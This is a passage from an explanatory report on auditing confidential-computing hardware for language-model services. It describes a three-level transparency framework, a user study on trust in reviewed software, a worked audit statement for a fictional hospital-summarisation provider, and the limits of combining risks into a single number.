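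The proposal handles changes better than the accountants' standard does. Each certification would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and auditors would flag or downgrade it after a material change. Auditors would also report whether they left something out because it was irrelevant, because they lacked resources or because the company denied access. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it.

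### The Confidential Computing Transparency framework

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) defines three levels for the software a TEE depends on, based on who reviews it. A component qualifies only if reviewers can examine it, sign a statement about it, and let users confirm through attestation that the reviewed version is running.

At level 1, the company's own reviewers read the source code before release. They sign an endorsement that contains the program's fingerprint and a validity period, and publish it in a transparency log. The user's software checks that the program named in the attestation report has a valid endorsement. The published endorsement prevents the company from later disowning a release, although outsiders still cannot see the code.

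Level 2 adds outside reviewers, such as auditors, regulators or large customers. The company lets them see the code and tells them which tools and settings it used to build the program. Each reviewer rebuilds the program, compares its fingerprint with the one in the log, and publishes a signed certificate describing what the review found. If reviewers cannot rebuild the program themselves, an independent build service can do so, but then everyone has to trust that service.

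At level 3, the company publishes the source code so that anyone can review it and issue a certificate. The company's own reviewers still take part, and ideally the outside reviewers from level 2 do too.

Outside reviews could delay an urgent security fix, so a company can release the fix first and promise in its endorsement that a certificate will follow by a stated date. Anyone who later finds a flaw can publish a signed warning. The company can then revoke its endorsement, or let it expire if it has a short validity period.

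The level alone does not show whether a component is safe. A level 3 component could have several certificates that describe serious flaws, so users or their software also have to consider the certificates' contents. One product can also have components at different levels. Intel publishes the TDX module's source code and supports reproducible builds, which is most of what level 3 requires, but it keeps MCHECK closed.

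The framework's best evidence is about correspondence, but the reviews can also provide evidence about coverage and enforcement. The framework leaves out hardware because the researchers know of no scalable way to check that a chip matches its design. Even at level 3, users must trust the manufacturer about the circuits and the signing keys.

### What the user study measured

The user study in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* tested whether the levels affect how comfortable people feel about sharing data. The researchers recruited 817 people online between August and November 2024 and analysed results from 758. About half saw a short explanation of confidential computing and answered three true-or-false questions. The others saw a version about a minute longer, which also covered the technology's limits and how reviews work, and answered ten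 multiple-choice questions.

Each participant then rated six imaginary virtual assistants. Each assistant needed a different kind of personal data, such as medical or financial records, and the researchers randomly assigned it one of the three levels or no review. They described all the reviewers as experts.

Participants in both groups were least comfortable with unreviewed apps. Those who saw the short explanation preferred level 2 and rated levels 1 and 3 about equally. With the longer explanation, comfort rose at each level, and three quarters of participants preferred level 3 to level 2. For financial data, both groups reversed their overall preference between levels 2 and 3.

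The longer explanation also reduced misunderstandings. In the group given the short explanation, 18% thought reviewers could see or alter users' data, compared with 6% in the group given the longer one. Another 11% of the short-explanation group thought outside reviewers were the only experts or had better access, and nobody in the other group did. These percentages apparently come from written answers, and only 286 of the 738 answers gave usable reasons.

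The study is good evidence that people prefer reviewed software and that a clearer explanation changes which reviews they prefer. It did not test whether people trust the right products, because the apps were imaginary and nobody could be right or wrong to trust them. A company could presumably make users more comfortable by advertising a careless review.

### A worked statement

An auditor could combine these methods in a statement with a row for each claim. Fernhill, a fictional company, runs a language model that summarises patients' letters for a hospital. It uses 400 servers in one guarded data centre, each with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It does not permit migration, and it accepts only TDX modules newer than 1.5.28, the latest version known to have the flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2026.

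Fernhill hires Alder, a fictional audit firm, which dates its statement 1 November 2026. The results for Fernhill are invented, but the published reviews of Intel's and NVIDIA's products are real.

| Claim | Evidence | Who gathered it and who paid | Version and date | Excluded | What would overturn it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuineness | Fernhill's verifier accepted reports only from the processors and GPUs on its list | Alder; Fernhill paid | Verifier 3.2, October 2026 | How Intel and NVIDIA protect keys; physical key extraction | Use of a listed chip's key on another machine | When the list or verifier changes, or on 1 November 2027 |
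| Coverage | Alder changed 46 start-up inputs one at a time. The measurements missed one change, and Fernhill fixed the gap | Alder; Fernhill paid | Release 3.2, October 2026 | Inputs that Alder did not think to change; the GPU's internal measurements | An unmeasured input that changes the service's behaviour | At the next release |
| Correspondence | Alder rebuilt the virtual machine's image from source and got the same measurement | Alder; Fernhill paid | Release 3.2, October 2026 | TDX module, MCHECK, GPU firmware, a compromised compiler | A rebuild that gives a different measurement | At the next release |
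| Enforcement | Swidowski and colleagues found five TDX vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed. Gu and colleagues found no exposed customer data on the GPU paths they could assess | Google staff with Intel's help; IBM Research and Ohio State University. Alder did not check the funding | TDX 1.5 as of mid-2025; H100 study published in 2026 | Later TDX changes, MCHECK, the quoting enclave, memory-access patterns, physical attacks, CUDA data | A working attack on the versions in use | When Intel or NVIDIA discloses a relevant flaw, or on 1 May 2027 |
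| Absence of hidden functions | None except the vendors' assurances | Intel and NVIDIA | Not applicable | All circuits and closed firmware | One undocumented function that exposes data | No evidence to lapse |
| Uniformity | Alder opened 115 randomly chosen servers and found no added devices | Alder; Fernhill paid | 5–16 October 2026 | Circuits inside the chips | One altered server | When anyone replaces or repairs hardware, or on 1 November 2027 |

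The statement also needs entries for trust in the people who supplied the evidence.

| Trust in | What the hospital must believe | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor: signing keys | Intel and NVIDIA have kept the listed chips' keys secret | Neither company has revoked a listed key; Alder did not inspect either company |
| Vendor: closed components | MCHECK, the GPU firmware and CUDA behave as their makers say | Very little; Intel disclosed flaws in MCHECK in 2025 |
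| Auditor: competence | Alder can find the kinds of fault it looked for | The hospital planted nine faults in a test copy, and Alder found seven |
| Auditor: independence | Fernhill's money did not influence the findings | Alder charged a fixed fee and sent its findings to the hospital and Fernhill on the same day; Fernhill provides 12% of its income |
| Auditor: access | Alder examined the service that patients' data pass through | Alder checked measurements from live servers, but could not see the cloud operator's management software |
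| Sample: selection | The list includes every server, and nobody could predict which ones Alder would open | Alder compared the list with purchase records and drew the sample jointly with the hospital |
| Sample: size | The hospital can tolerate a few altered servers | The inspection had a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered servers, but only a 26% chance of finding a single one |
| Sample: test sensitivity | Inspectors would notice 90% of added devices | They found 18 of 20 dummy devices in a trial |

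In the enforcement row, Google reviewed the TDX module as it was in 2025, but Fernhill runs a later version, and the hospital has no independent review of what Intel changed in between. A simple list of findings could have hidden this mismatch. The gap in the correspondence row would be easier to close, because Alder could have rebuilt the TDX module from Intel's published source code.

Brundage and colleagues report that other professions typically start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Alder's figure, 12% of its income, falls between these thresholds, so the statement gives the percentage instead of simply calling the firm independent.

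The statement leaves the decision to the hospital. Swidowski and colleagues write that customers can delegate verification to another company but "must ultimately own that decision". France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers confidential computing insufficient on its own to secure an entire system. The hospital might therefore remove patients' names from the letters before sending them, which would reduce the harm from a failure in any of the six rows.

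### Whether to use one number

Accountants generally avoid giving a single figure, such as a 90% chance that the data are safe, though a busy reader might prefer one. The IAASB standard divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts: how prone the subject is to error, whether the company's own controls would miss an error, and whether the accountant would miss it too. The standard treats the assessment of these risks as professional judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", although someone could assign each part a probability and multiply them.

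As with chip makers that share a factory, multiplication misleads when failures have a common cause. Suppose three outside teams review a platform, and each misses 20% of its flaws. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of the flaws are in a closed component that none of the teams can read. Each team misses all of these and one ninth of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 20%. The share that all three miss is now

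0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%.

That is nearly 13 times as many, even though each team is as good as before. A fourth team without access to the closed component would hardly reduce the figure.

Combining the six claims can produce an error in the other direction. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If one cause, such as a dishonest vendor, would make them all fail together, the chance is 95%. If no two ever fail together, it is 70%. An auditor who does not know how the failures are related can say only that the chance is between 70% and 95%. Even this range depends on the 95% figures, and Alder has no data for estimating the figure for hidden functions.

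Numbers are much more useful for the sample, because without them a reader can't tell a serious inspection from a token one. If Alder had opened 20 servers instead of 115, it could still have written that it "inspected a random sample and found no added devices". But by the sampling formula, its chance of finding at least one of ten altered servers would have been 37% instead of 95%.

These figures are uncertain. Finding 18 of 20 dummy devices is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 72%, which would lower the chance of finding one of the ten altered servers from 95% to 90%. Alder should therefore report the trial result and describe the dummies so that readers can judge how closely they resemble a real attacker's device.

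It would be better for Alder to give numbers for the sample, describe the other entries in words, and leave out the total. If Alder published a total, readers could easily mistake a guess about Intel's and NVIDIA's honesty for something Alder had measured. Some people will still want one, because the hospital's decision about whether to use the service implies a view about the overall risk, but the hospital can make its own estimate.

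### Whether anyone reads the caveats

Fernhill's two tables have 14 rows, and a hospital manager may not read any of them. A long statement could even help a careless vendor, who could respond to a failure by pointing to a warning deep in the document. A single grade is easier to remember, but it doesn't show which claim is weak.

Experiments with other kinds of report suggest that a short, prominent warning works better than a long explanation. Readers of accountants' reports could not tell limited from reasonable assurance unless the report included a sentence comparing the two. In another experiment, people responded more strongly to a label for poor evidence than to one for good evidence, and adding the reason for the label made no difference. People judged AI products with no trustworthiness label about as favourably as products with a middling one. An auditor should therefore write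 "none" where there is no evidence, because readers may assume that a blank is acceptable. None of these experiments involved a hardware audit, so the results may not carry over exactly.

Software can also check some of the conditions, as it already can with the hash in a S.A.F.E. short-form report. Fernhill's key server could withhold the model's decryption key if a server was not on the list, if the server's software differed from release 3.2, or if an entry in the statement had expired. It could not check whether Alder was independent or whether there were hidden functions.

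The hospital's managers would then need to read only the warnings that software cannot act on. Alder could list three of them at the top of the first page: it has no evidence on whether the chips contain hidden functions, someone with physical access to a server might extract its keys, and the inspection would probably have missed a single altered server.
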